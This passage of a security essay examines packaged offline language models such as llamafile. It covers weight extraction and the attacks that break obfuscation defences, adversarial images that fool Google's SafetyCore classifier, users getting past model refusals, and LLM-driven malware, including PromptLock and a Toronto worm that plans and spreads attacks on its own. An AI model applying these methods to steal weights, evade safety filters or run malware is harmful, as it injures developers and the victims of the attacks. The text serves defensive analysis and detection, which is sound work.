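A signature normally stays valid even if the signer later withdraws approval of the file, so Maria's signature on the bad package will still pass the check next year. A hostile mirror can also offer an old official llamafile with known faults instead of the current one, since the old signature is genuine. Users can protect themselves by checking the version number against the project's own site. Some update systems prevent this with a signed list of current versions that expires after a short time, but a package that never connects to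 the network can't fetch one.

From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, requires a manufacturer that learns that somebody is exploiting a fault in its product to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The duty covers products already on the market, but a fault known only from a researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger it.

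Whether this applies to a package's maker depends mainly on whether they supply it commercially. A company that sells a product containing a llamafile is clearly covered, but Mozilla.ai's position is less clear because it gives llamafile away. Free software can count as commercial under the act if, for example, the supplier uses it to make money from other services. The act also has a category for organizations that support open-source software intended for commercial use, which must also report exploited faults in software they help to develop. Mozilla.ai probably falls into one of these two categories.

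Maria has no such duty if she shares her packages as a hobby. Hugging Face doesn't have it either, because the act doesn't treat hosting a file on an open repository as supplying it. If criminals start exploiting a fault in her package, the act requires neither Maria nor Hugging Face to tell Alice.

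## Taking the weights out of a package

The risks described so far are to the user, from people who make or alter packages. If a package contains a secret model, the model's developer is also at risk, because the user may extract the weights from the file or from the machine's memory.

The user of a package already has the weights on their disk, whereas someone who breaks into a developer's data centre has to send them out over the network without anyone noticing. The weights are large, so this is slow. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief can compress weights much further than ordinary users do, because the thief can repair the damage later with some extra training. They estimate that this could cut the time needed from months to days.

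Taking the weights out of a package is also different from imitation, in which someone asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Imitation works on hosted services too. The imitator gets similar behaviour but not the weights, and Brown and colleagues note that such copies usually perform much worse than the original.

Extraction matters mainly when a company packages a private model or a private fine-tune (an existing model trained further on someone's own data), since open weights are already public. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives medicine, law and finance as examples, and points out that a fine-tuned model can be as sensitive as the data it was trained on. Some packages also contain a system prompt that the packager wants to keep secret.

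### Models that were easy to copy

Anyone with an ordinary ZIP program can copy the model out of a llamafile. According to *Technical details*, easy access to the weights is an advantage of using ZIP instead of inventing a new format. The copy is a normal GGUF file at whatever precision the packager chose, so a package with Q4_K_M weights yields those weights, not the developer's 16-bit originals.

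System prompts are no safer than the weights. A packager can put one in the llamafile's default options or chat template, and both are plain text. Encrypting the prompt wouldn't help much, since the program has to give it to the model as text, and users can often get a model to repeat its instructions by asking.

Someone who has copied a model can run it, study its weights to learn how it works, or retrain it to behave differently. People have done all three with models from Google.

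The Hugging Face user wave-on-discord has republished the Gemini Nano weights that Chrome stores on people's disks. The user describes the upload, *gemini-nano*, as "gemini nano extracted from chrome" and reports that MediaPipe, Google's library for running models on devices, can load it. The uploader copied the model without fully understanding it. They first thought it had no chat training, then changed their mind, and they didn't know what an accompanying adapter was for. Hugging Face lists two fine-tuned versions of the upload, so somebody has also retrained it.

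Guyomard and colleagues read the weights of SafetyCore, the nudity detector that Google Messages uses to blur explicit images and show a warning. The model wasn't encrypted, but it was in a format for running models, not for analysing them, and its weights were 8-bit whole numbers. The researchers used a conversion tool to turn these back into approximate ordinary weights, and saw no significant difference in the model's behaviour.

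With the weights, the researchers could calculate which tiny changes to an image's pixels would most affect the model's answer. They changed three harmless pictures in ways too small for people to notice, and Google Messages blurred all three. They say the same method would let explicit images through, but for ethical reasons they didn't show this. All Android devices use the same model, so an image that fools one phone should fool the others.

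They also tried and failed to reconstruct the kind of images Google had used for training, so having the weights doesn't necessarily reveal the training data. The pixel method is also harder to apply to a language model, because nobody can change a word by an imperceptible amount.

### Why an offline model can be copied

Google hadn't encrypted SafetyCore's model, but there is a general argument that better protection would only have delayed the researchers:

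1. A program that runs a model offline must at some moment hold usable weights on the user's machine.
2. The user controls that machine.
3. So the user can obtain the weights.

A program might decrypt one layer at a time so that the complete model is never in memory at once, but a patient user can still collect the layers one after another.

The claim about control is true of most PCs, whose owners can read the memory of any program they run. It is less true of phones, where owners usually have to get around the manufacturer's restrictions first. But only one user needs the skill and patience to extract a secret model. Once that person publishes the weights, as wave-on-discord did, others can download them.

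Developers can try to make either premise false. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security on mobile devices, concludes that the existing defences all give partial protection and have significant drawbacks.

### Encrypted files

CryptoTensors, a format by Zhu and colleagues, is an encrypted version of safetensors. It encrypts each tensor with its own random key, then encrypts those keys with a master key. The header stays readable, so existing software can still find each tensor. A digital signature protects the header from changes. The file can also state conditions for using the model. To open the file, the loading program gets the master key from a local file or from a server that first checks those conditions.

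The main cost is slower loading. Zhu and colleagues measured it in two common engines, Hugging Face's Transformers and vLLM. These are their results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Measurement | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Loading in Transformers | 4.6 s | 25.6 s |
| Loading in vLLM | 1.7 s | 27.1 s |
| Generation in Transformers | 22.0 tokens/s | 22.3 tokens/s |
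| Generation in vLLM | 115.9 tokens/s | 112.9 tokens/s |

They report that loading in vLLM is about eight times slower on average, but their own timings for six models show slowdowns of 6 to 20 times, with an average of 13. When they loaded one 300 MB tensor, decryption took under 14% of the time, and copying data in memory took most of the rest, so a better program could probably load the files much faster.

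A llamafile would also lose the benefits of mapping its weights from the disk, because the engine would need a separate decrypted copy in memory.

Encryption works well against people who have the file but not the key, such as the operator of a mirror. Zhu and colleagues designed CryptoTensors on the assumption that the attacker has no key. But a paying customer has the key, or a program that can get it, and the program keeps the decrypted weights in memory. Guyomard and colleagues explain that someone with full control of the device can capture the model from memory while the engine loads it. Most engines are open source, so the code that loads the model isn't hard to find.

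If a self-contained package runs on any computer without a network connection, it must contain the decryption key, so everyone who has the package also has the key. A package that gets the key from a server isn't fully offline.

A program could in principle use the weights without decrypting them, through *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. But according to Zhu and colleagues, one pass takes several minutes even for a model with about 100 million parameters. A language model needs at least one pass for every token, so at three minutes per pass, the 52-token answer in the *Quickstart* example would take more than two and a half hours instead of 0.4 seconds.

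Even fast homomorphic encryption wouldn't protect the weights in an offline package. Somebody has to decrypt the answer, and in ordinary homomorphic encryption the same key also decrypts the weights. If the user has that key, the weights aren't secret, and if only the developer has it, the user has to send every answer to the developer for decryption.

### Weights hidden in the program

A developer can compile the weights into the program as constants instead of shipping a model file. The program then has no GGUF header to search for and doesn't need to list the names and dimensions of the tensors. The model runs at normal speed, so the only drawbacks are the size limits and rebuilding that this method always involves.

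Building the weights into the program hides them from someone who only looks for model files. But they are still in the program, and they are hard to overlook when they make up nearly all of it. Someone who wants to use them elsewhere has to work out where each tensor begins and how the layers fit together. That takes skill, though much less if the model belongs to a well-known family whose structure is public. Anyone who only wants to run the model can copy the whole program instead.

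*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another scheme that changes the weights. It multiplies the weights of some layers by secret factors and corrects for them later in the calculation. Part of each correction is in the program, and the rest depends on a key that the developer gives to each user. For example, if the scheme halves a layer's weights, the result must be multiplied by 2. The program might contain the factor 8 and the user's key the factor 0.25. Without the key, the model gives wrong answers.

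This makes a stolen copy less useful, and the developer can add new users without changing the model. But Song and colleagues assume that authorized users don't share their keys, and a user who wants to give the model away can include the key. The program has to combine the two factors whenever it runs, so a user who controls the machine could also record the correct values as it does.

### Memory that the user can't read

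Some processors can set aside an area of memory, called a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can't read. Intel's version is SGX, and many phones have Arm's TrustZone. The developer's server can require proof from the processor of which program is running in the protected area before sending that program the key to the model. The user owns the machine but doesn't control all of it, so the argument's second premise is false.

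Running a whole model inside a TEE is slow, because protected memory is often small and most TEEs can't include the graphics card. A typical memory limit on older systems is 128 MB, while 8 billion parameters at 4.5 bits each take up 4.5 GB. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) calls it impractical to run an entire state-of-the-art language model this way. Xiong et al. (2025), in *LoRO*, report that running models wholly inside a TEE took 112 times as long.

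Newer hardware reduces the problem. Recent Nvidia graphics cards for servers have their own protected memory, but few people have one at home. *ASGARD* describes a way to bring the accelerator on existing Arm chips into the protected area with almost no loss of speed. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses TrustZone to protect language models on phones.

Protected memory can also leak. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier studies that recovered weights by causing memory errors or by watching the traffic between a computer's components. These attacks are much harder than copying a file, but a computer's owner, unlike a remote attacker, has unlimited time with the machine and can open the case.

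If the hardware works as intended, this is the strongest of the defences. It doesn't suit a program like llamafile, though, because the model would run only on particular chips and would need a key from the developer's server at least once.

### Obfuscated weights

Since a whole model is too slow in most TEEs, researchers have tried to keep only the secrets there. The graphics card does the heavy multiplication with scrambled weights, and the TEE unscrambles the result. Suppose $W$ is a matrix of weights and $X$ is the input. The TEE multiplies each column of $W$ by a secret number (the matrix $D$) and shuffles the columns (the matrix $\Pi$). The graphics card receives $WD\Pi$ and returns $XWD\Pi$, and the TEE reverses the two steps:

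$$(XWD\Pi)\,\Pi^{-1}D^{-1} = XW$$

When $W$ has 768 columns of 768 numbers, undoing the scaling takes only 1/768 as many multiplications as calculating $XW$. The user can read everything on the graphics card but sees only scrambled weights, so the first premise seems to be false.

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found a weakness that many of these schemes share. A column of numbers in a matrix has a length and a direction, like an arrow. Scaling changes only the column's length, and shuffling changes only its place in the matrix. Most private models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, and fine-tuning hardly changes the directions, so the protected columns still point in nearly the same directions as the public model's.

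Suppose a column of the public model is (3, 4), fine-tuning changes it to (3.1, 3.9), and the TEE doubles it to (6.2, 7.8). The result still points within two degrees of the original public column, and it is almost at a right angle to another public column, (4, −3). Anyone who has the public model can therefore work out the secret shuffle by matching columns that point in nearly the same direction.

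Their attack, ArrowMatch, uses this weakness and less than 1% as much training data as the private model's developer had. They tried it on five published schemes, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained copies on the same data without access to the private weights. ArrowMatch's copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as these, and copies made from unprotected weights were 1.70 times as accurate, so the five schemes made almost no difference.

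Wang and colleagues then proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which also turns the arrows. It adds a different multiple of one secret vector $v$ to each column $w_i$:

$$\bar{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are secret numbers. ArrowMatch's copies were then only 1.10 times as accurate as copies made without the weights. The researchers timed GPT2-XL, their largest model, on a PC with SGX:

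| What the TEE does | Time per input |
|---|---|
| Runs the whole model | 23.3 s |
| Scrambles the weights with ArrowCloak | 6.4 s |
| Scrambles them with ShadowNet, an older scheme | 6.0 s |
| Leaves the weights readable on the graphics card | 4.3 s |

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) broke ArrowCloak about a year after it appeared. ArrowCloak adds the same vector $v$ to every column. An attacker can find the direction of $v$ from the whole matrix, though not from a single column, and then remove it. The attack needs no training data and doesn't query the private model. It matched at least 99.92% of the columns correctly in all six tests. For three text and image classifiers, the copies gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

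Wang and colleagues had also offered a mathematical argument for ArrowCloak's security. They wrote the problem of recovering the weights in the form of *learning with errors*, which cryptographers believe is very hard. Liu and colleagues object that a hard problem can have easy special cases, so this does not show that recovering the weights is hard. Wang and colleagues would have had to show the reverse, that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors.

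Using more secret vectors helps, but at a price. With 64 of them, Liu and colleagues' copy of a two-way classifier still agreed with the original 95.5% of the time. With 512, agreement fell to 48%, no better than tossing a coin. But for a matrix of 768 × 768 weights, correcting for 512 vectors takes

$$\frac{2 \times 512}{768} \approx 1.33$$

times as many multiplications as the original calculation. The TEE would do less work if it ignored the graphics card and did the multiplication itself.

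In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that the problem goes beyond individual schemes. They found that a whole group of published schemes combine the same four techniques, namely shuffling, scaling, changing a few scattered weights, and adding a few secret vectors. Any combination of these can be written as

$$(W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

where $S$ holds the scattered changes and $L$ the added vectors. An attack on this formula is therefore an attack on the whole group. Theirs, called Collapse, produced copies with these average accuracies over ten combinations of model and task:

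| What the attacker has | Average accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| The unprotected weights | 91.1% |
| Weights protected by one of five published schemes | 90.3% to 90.6% |
| Weights protected by all four techniques at once | 90.0% |
| No private weights | 62.5% |

Many of these schemes help the attacker by regularly changing their secret numbers, which is normally good security practice. Each change produces another scrambled version of the same weights, and an attacker can compare the versions to find what they have in common.

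Zhou and colleagues also propose a new scheme that mixes both the columns and the rows. It takes about as long as ArrowCloak and brought the average accuracy of the copies down to 62.2%, the level of an attacker without the weights. Results varied widely, though. In one test the copy was 16 percentage points better than one made without the weights, and in another it was 15 points worse. The researchers tested the scheme only against Collapse, their attack on the older schemes. They make no general claim of security, and ArrowCloak had looked just as good when tested against ArrowMatch.

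*SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes the existing schemes as either secure and slow or fast and insecure. ArrowMatch, Collapse and the attack by Liu and colleagues all compare the scrambled weights with a public model, so in their current form they wouldn't work on a model that a developer trained from scratch and never published. Most companies that package a private model probably start from a public one, though, because training from scratch costs so much more.

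Many developers fine-tune a model by training only adapters and leaving the public weights unchanged. For these models, it may be enough to protect the adapters, which are the private part. Putting every adapter in the TEE causes delays because data has to move back and forth between the TEE and the graphics card, so *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) protects only the adapters that would be most useful to a thief.

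### Running, reading and retraining

A defence that stops people from running a stolen copy may do little to stop them from reading the weights, and the reverse is also true:

| Defence | Running a copy | Reading the weights | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in a llamafile | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Encrypted file | Needs the key | Needs the key, or access to the memory of a machine that has it | Possible after reading |
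| Compiled-in weights | Easy | Takes skill | Possible after working out the model's structure |
| Corrections tied to a user's key | Needs the key | Gives scaled weights without the key | Harder without the key |
| Scrambled weights with a TEE | Needs the TEE's secrets | Attacks recover close approximations | Possible with the approximations |
| Whole model in a TEE | Needs an approved chip | Needs a fault in the hardware | Needs a fault in the hardware |

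The protection a developer needs depends on which of these would do harm. A company that sells a legal assistant may mostly care about unpaid copies. Keys tied to individual customers would discourage casual copying, though a determined customer could get around them. Unpaid copies hardly matter for SafetyCore, since Google gives the service away. The harm there comes from someone reading the weights, and keys wouldn't prevent that if every phone had one.

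Developers can also prepare for theft by hiding a *watermark* in the weights, a pattern that lets them recognize a copy later. Brown and colleagues tested watermarks as a response to theft from servers and found that they required few resources and were fairly robust. A company could trace a published copy to its source by giving each customer a slightly different watermark. But a watermark doesn't stop anyone from using the copy, and Song and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes detect, remove or forge one.

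Even perfect hardware protection would not stop an attacker from imitating the model using its answers. In Wang and colleagues' view, the best a defence can do is limit an attacker to asking the model questions. A hosted service can limit the number of questions and close suspicious accounts, but the developer of a packaged model never sees the questions, and users can ask as many as their computers can process.

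## What packaging adds to the misuse of language models

Some people who run a packaged model will use it to harm others. Most of this risk comes from open weights, which people can also run without a package. Comparing the same weights in three forms helps show what packaging adds.

### The same weights in three forms

| | Hosted service | Bare GGUF file | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The model's own, plus the provider's filters | The model's own | The model's own |
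| Rate limits | The provider sets them | The speed of the user's computer | The speed of the user's computer |
| Account bans | The provider can close an account | No account to close | No account to close |
| Logging | The provider can record every request | Only what the user's software keeps | Only what the user's software keeps |
| Withdrawal | The provider can switch the model off | Downloaded copies remain | Downloaded copies remain, each with a working engine |
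| Skill | Opening a web page | Installing an engine and choosing a file | Starting one file |
| Hardware | Almost any device | Enough memory for the model | The same, and under 4 GB on Windows |

The big differences are between the first column and the other two. A package differs from a GGUF file mainly in the skill it requires and slightly in what happens after withdrawal.

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. That training is in the weights, so all three forms have it, but a hosted service can also check requests and answers with filters that its users can't remove. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who run a model themselves control everything around it and can get past its refusals. They can also switch to a version that somebody has retrained not to refuse.

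Providers' controls do hinder criminals. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) tested only open-weight models, partly because cloud providers respond to requests for malware by suspending accounts or revoking keys (the passwords that programs use to reach a hosted model). Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* describes malware with a built-in key as fragile because the provider can revoke the key. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) reports that a search of VirusTotal's files found 647 such keys, about 99.5% of which no longer worked.

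But criminals can get around these controls. Many services offer free accounts to anyone with a disposable e-mail address, and some middlemen sell access for cryptocurrency without asking who the buyer is. Attackers can also use models on other people's servers. Fishbein's team scanned about 4,500 machines running eleven kinds of AI software and found that 59% of the llama.cpp servers were open to strangers. Fishbein considers this the most durable route, because the owner pays for the hardware and usually doesn't notice the intrusion.

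A llamafile contains the same kind of server, so if its owner opens it to the internet, criminals may use it for free.

Malware can use an open-weight model without including a copy of it. LameHug, a program that steals documents, uses Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B, whose weights anyone can download, but it reaches the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, according to Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload*. At 4.5 bits each, the weights would take up about 18 GB. Using the hosted copy saves the attackers from delivering that much data, but it also lets Hugging Face cut off their access.

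### PromptLock

Ransomware is malware that locks or steals someone's files and demands money. In August 2025, the security company ESET found a ransomware program on VirusTotal that used a language model to write its code during an attack. ESET (2025) named it PromptLock and called it the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET hadn't seen it in any real attack and suspected that it was a demonstration or an unfinished project. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks*, the sample address for ransom payments appeared to belong to Bitcoin's anonymous creator, so the payments probably wouldn't have reached the attacker.

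PromptLock turned out to be Raz and colleagues' research prototype. They contacted ESET, which updated its announcement on 3 September. Their engineering school, NYU Tandon, says they had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal during testing, that nothing in the files showed their academic origin, and that the program doesn't work outside the laboratory.

The program takes up about 10 MB and contains written instructions for a model, but no model. The smaller of the two models used, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, is about 14 GB, or about 1,400 times as large. The researchers ran both models in Ollama on a machine with two server graphics cards, and the test victims were on another machine on the same local network.

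Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* found that the sample sent its requests to a fixed network address, which agrees with the description from the researchers who built it. Accounts of PromptLock often misstate where the model ran. ESET wrote that it used the model "locally", and Fishbein lists the model as running on the infected computer. The model was local only in the sense that no commercial service was involved. An ESET researcher told CyberScoop that attackers using this design don't need to put the model in the victim's network, since they can connect to a server of their own.

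The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, often refused to read private files, and that step succeeded in only 23% of its runs, compared with 93% for gpt-oss-20b. The rest of the attack usually went ahead. The smaller model had trouble with encryption, and its code followed the intended standard in only one of the eight runs in which it managed to encrypt files. Such errors can still harm the victim, because faulty encryption can leave even the attacker unable to recover the files.

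A complete attack used about 23,000 tokens, which Raz and colleagues price at $0.70 on OpenAI's hosted GPT-5. Running a model locally therefore saves a criminal very little money per attack, but it frees them from the provider's rules.

### A small model on the target computer

In 2025 the security company Dreadnode built a prototype that ran its language model on the computer it was attacking (Clark, *Import AI 432*). The model, Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini, had to gain administrator rights on a Windows computer with a badly configured service, then create a text file as proof. The model succeeded, though the developer had to write special tools for it and refine its instructions many times.

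Dreadnode's developer was interested in computers that come with a model installed, such as Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs. Malware on such a computer could use that model instead of bringing one or contacting a server. The test computer was the developer's own gaming desktop. Clark notes that most computers have neither a built-in model nor a chip powerful enough to run one well.

### The Toronto worm

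A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to another. Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by patching the flaws those attacks exploit. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built a worm that uses a language model to plan a separate attack for each computer. They informed the Canadian government before publishing their results in June 2026, and they withheld many details of the design.

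The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. They had deliberately given each machine at least one known kind of weakness. The worm ran without human help, using an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics card with 80 GB of memory.

| Average per run | Result |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 |
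| Machines on which the worm gained administrator rights | 23.1 |
| Machines to which it copied itself | 20.4 |

The paper reports that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but it took over 23.1 of 33 machines, which is 70%. The 73.8% figure is the share of the 31.3 identified weaknesses that the worm exploited. The worm copied itself to 61.8% of the network.

In these runs, every copy of the worm sent its queries to a model on a shared pool of graphics cards rather than on the captured machines, because the researchers had only 30 cards for all their experiments. In a separate test, they gave the target machines real graphics cards, and the worm succeeded in installing the model there in 22 of 32 attempts. The worm is designed so that copies on machines without a suitable card send their queries to captured machines that have one.

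No machine in the experiment had antivirus software or any other active defence, and every machine could reach every other. A real company's network would mix a few weak machines with many well-protected ones, and the experiment doesn't show how the worm would perform there. The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network.

Still, the experiment shows that a model small enough to run on one graphics card can drive such an attack, which several earlier evaluations had cast doubt on. Guan and colleagues attribute the different result to the software around the model, which records the information the worm has gathered and supplies reference material when the model needs it. An ordinary llamafile doesn't include such software, and someone able to write it could install llama.cpp without needing a llamafile.

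### No confirmed criminal case

Published reports up to the summer of 2026 contain no confirmed case of criminals using a model bundled with its engine in one program. Fishbein lists five malware families that call a language model while they run, and none includes its own model. The table adds the two other research prototypes.

| Program | Where the model ran |
|---|---|
| MalTerminal | OpenAI's service |
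| PROMPTFLUX | Google's service |
| LameHug | Hugging Face's service |
| QUIETVAULT | Unknown; it uses AI tools already on the victim's computer, which often call a hosted model |
| PromptLock (research) | A separate machine on the local network |
| Dreadnode's prototype (research) | The target computer |
| Toronto worm (research) | A shared pool of graphics cards, and captured machines in a separate test |

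ThaiCERT's *Hackers Begin Using LLM Models to Develop “Intelligent Malware”* (2025), which summarizes a Google report, says that many malicious programs that use language models are still prototypes but that QUIETVAULT has appeared in real attacks.

The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers find much of this malware on VirusTotal, but a program that carries a model of several gigabytes is too large to upload there. If a fraudster uses a llamafile at home to write messages, the victims see only the messages, which don't show where the model ran.

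Criminals also have practical reasons not to put a model in their malware. A 10 MB program arrives in under a second over a connection of 100 megabits per second, while 14 GB takes almost 19 minutes. Splunk concluded that PromptLock was research because delivering a model that large to a victim isn't feasible. Packaged as a single program, it would also be far over the Windows size limit. Smaller models such as Phi-3-mini, which would need about 2.3 GB in the Q4_K_M type, do fit, and Splunk thinks even models under 2 GB might write usable malicious code.

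The victim's computer also has to run the model. Splunk tried gpt-oss-20b on a virtual machine with 16 GB of memory and eight processor cores, but the model answered so slowly that requests timed out, so the researchers sent PromptLock's requests by hand.

A model running on the victim's computer would also be much easier to notice, because it would take up gigabytes of memory and keep the processor or graphics card busy for minutes at a time. Raz and colleagues found that PromptLock caused little disk or processor activity and sent less than 30 KB per second over the network. They attribute this to the small number of files it attacks, but the heavy computation also ran on another machine.

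These obstacles don't affect someone who runs a package on their own computer. A person can commit fraud, harass people or spread propaganda without sending the model to anyone.

### Does saving a step matter?

One view is that packaging adds almost nothing to misuse. Anyone can download the same weights as a GGUF file and open it with a free model runner. Splunk notes that recent versions of Ollama have their own graphical interface, so running a bare model no longer takes much skill. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT LMAFL 300* credits llamafile with removing the need for installation and configuration, but a criminal has to install and configure a model runner only once. Packaging doesn't make the model more capable or supply the hardware to run it. People with harmful plans can also use free hosted accounts or strangers' unprotected servers, which need no installation and often offer a better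 model.

The opposing view is that small obstacles matter when many people face them. Someone who would give up on an installation guide may still manage to rename a file and open it. One skilled person can choose a model that doesn't refuse, add standing instructions, and give the package to any number of unskilled people, who need neither an account nor a network connection. A package can also run from a USB stick on a school or office computer where users aren't allowed to install software.

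The Toronto experiment offers some support for the second view, since installation was an obstacle for the worm. The model kept making mistakes when it set up the software its copies needed, so the researchers had to give it special installation tools. With them, it copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over. But those tools solved the problem without a package, which suggests that packaging matters less to people who can write their own software.

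The disagreement is ultimately about how many people want to misuse a model, own a computer powerful enough to run it, can start a packaged model but can't install a model runner, and have no hosted service that would meet their needs. No published study has counted them. The group is probably small, because each condition excludes many people and model runners keep getting easier to install. It would be larger for simple harms, such as abusive or fraudulent messages, than for breaking into computers, which takes other skills.

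Criminals who sell models have their own reason to avoid packages. Fishbein reports that services such as WormGPT, which advertise models without content filters, sell subscriptions. A customer who bought a package could copy it or extract the weights, and would have no reason to pay again.

### Copies that nobody can recall

The provider of a hosted model can change it for everyone at once. If people discover that the model gives dangerous advice on some subject, the provider can add a filter the same day, or withdraw the model. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can only ask people to delete their copies.

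Almost everyone would have to agree. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a model and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that no copy remains is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.004\%$$

and a single remaining copy is enough for somebody to publish the model again. Fishbein's scan came across miqu-70b, a leaked prototype of a model from the French company Mistral, on a computer that had exposed its owner's collection of 35 models to the internet. Mistral never officially released the prototype.

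Old models can also stay dangerous. The Toronto researchers included three machines with faults that became public in 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm looked up published descriptions of the faults while running and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An old copy of a model may therefore become more useful to an attacker as people publish new information.

Models released as bare GGUF files already can't be recalled, so packaging removes little control, but it does remove one weak form. The makers of a model runner could release an update that blocks a particular model or drops support for its architecture. Users could avoid this by keeping the old version or changing the source code, but some wouldn't bother. A package includes its own engine, so such an update wouldn't affect it.

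Public pressure on distributors, such as asking Hugging Face to remove a page, works equally well for packaged and unpackaged models. Removing the page makes a model harder to find, which may be enough to stop casual misuse, but it doesn't affect people who already have a copy.

### What honest users gain

This independence from a provider is also why many people want a local model. Splunk points out that companies can use one without sending sensitive information to a cloud provider. A doctor could summarize patient notes, or a lawyer could search a client's documents, without trusting another company with the data.

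8kSec, a security training company, gives examples from its own field. Malware analysts who upload a sample to a hosted model may break a sharing agreement or alert the criminals who made the malware. They often work on networks with no outside connection, where they can't use a hosted model. They may also want a model to sort a million log entries, which gets expensive when a provider charges per token.

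These are benefits of local models in general. Packaging extends them to people who can't install software or aren't allowed to, and it helps most where there is no network to download missing parts from. Someone can carry a package into an isolated laboratory on a USB stick and run it there, as long as the computers have the graphics drivers it needs or it can run without them.

Packages also help people repeat earlier work. According to Fishbein, the MalTerminal malware relies on an interface that OpenAI has since retired. Retiring an interface is helpful when malware depends on it, but it also breaks scientific experiments that use the same interface. With a package, a scientist can keep the exact weights, template and engine together and publish the file's digest.

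Random sampling and rounding can still make a packaged model's answers vary, though the package removes most other causes of variation. If the engine picks tokens at random, the scientist must also record the sampling settings and the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. Different processors can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding slightly. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one scores higher, and every later token may then differ too.

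### Detecting a model that nobody approved

Companies have begun to look for "shadow AI", language models that employees run without permission. Splunk's *Analytics Story* says companies do this because such models process company data without monitoring and may break company rules. The methods used to find these models could also reveal one run by an intruder.

Two of Splunk's methods look for names. The first, in *Detection*, raises an alert when somebody starts a program with a known name, such as `koboldcpp.exe` or `jan.exe`, or runs a command that mentions an AI library. The second, which Soto describes in *LLM Model File Creation*, watches for new model files, including those ending in `.gguf`.

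Both rules work better for model runners than for packages. A package is usually named after its model, and there are thousands of models. Its GGUF data is inside the executable, so downloading it creates no file ending in `.gguf`. A company would do better to look for signs that are harder to hide, such as an executable of several gigabytes, a program that holds most of the computer's memory for hours, or an unexpected web server on port 8080. Video games and editing software can look similar, so somebody still has to check each alert.

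Packaging makes unapproved use of models easier to stop at companies that allow only approved programs to run. On Windows, such a rule blocks an unknown llamafile like any other unknown program. It doesn't block a bare GGUF file, which is only data, so if the company has approved a model runner for some other purpose, an employee can open any model with it.

Other proposals focus on what a model does. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) considers intruders who use a model the victim has already installed. It suggests recording and filtering requests and answers, and raising an alert when somebody asks for an unusual amount of code or uses the model at odd hours. It also suggests limiting the model to the tools it needs and letting users switch off code generation. Security teams could share rules for recognizing misuse, as they already do for network attacks.

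Splunk tested one such method by searching Ollama's records after running PromptLock. The search flagged 90 events that suggested an overloaded system, along with other signs. But the test machine was underpowered for the model, and Splunk acknowledges that slow hardware or ordinary maintenance can produce the same signs.

If the model is on another machine, defenders can monitor the network instead. Dongaonkar, in *AI Meets Ransomware*, recommends watching for traffic to Ollama servers. Raz and colleagues suggest restricting which AI services a company's computers can contact. They also suggest planting decoy files that no honest program would open, which works wherever the model is, even if it came in a package. Against worms, Guan and colleagues recommend faster repairs and dividing a network into sections so that one infected machine can't reach all the others.

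All these methods work only on a computer the defender controls. A fraudster who runs a llamafile at home can leave out the monitoring software. In a company, recording every request also reduces the privacy that made a local model attractive, because the employer's security staff can read what employees ask it.
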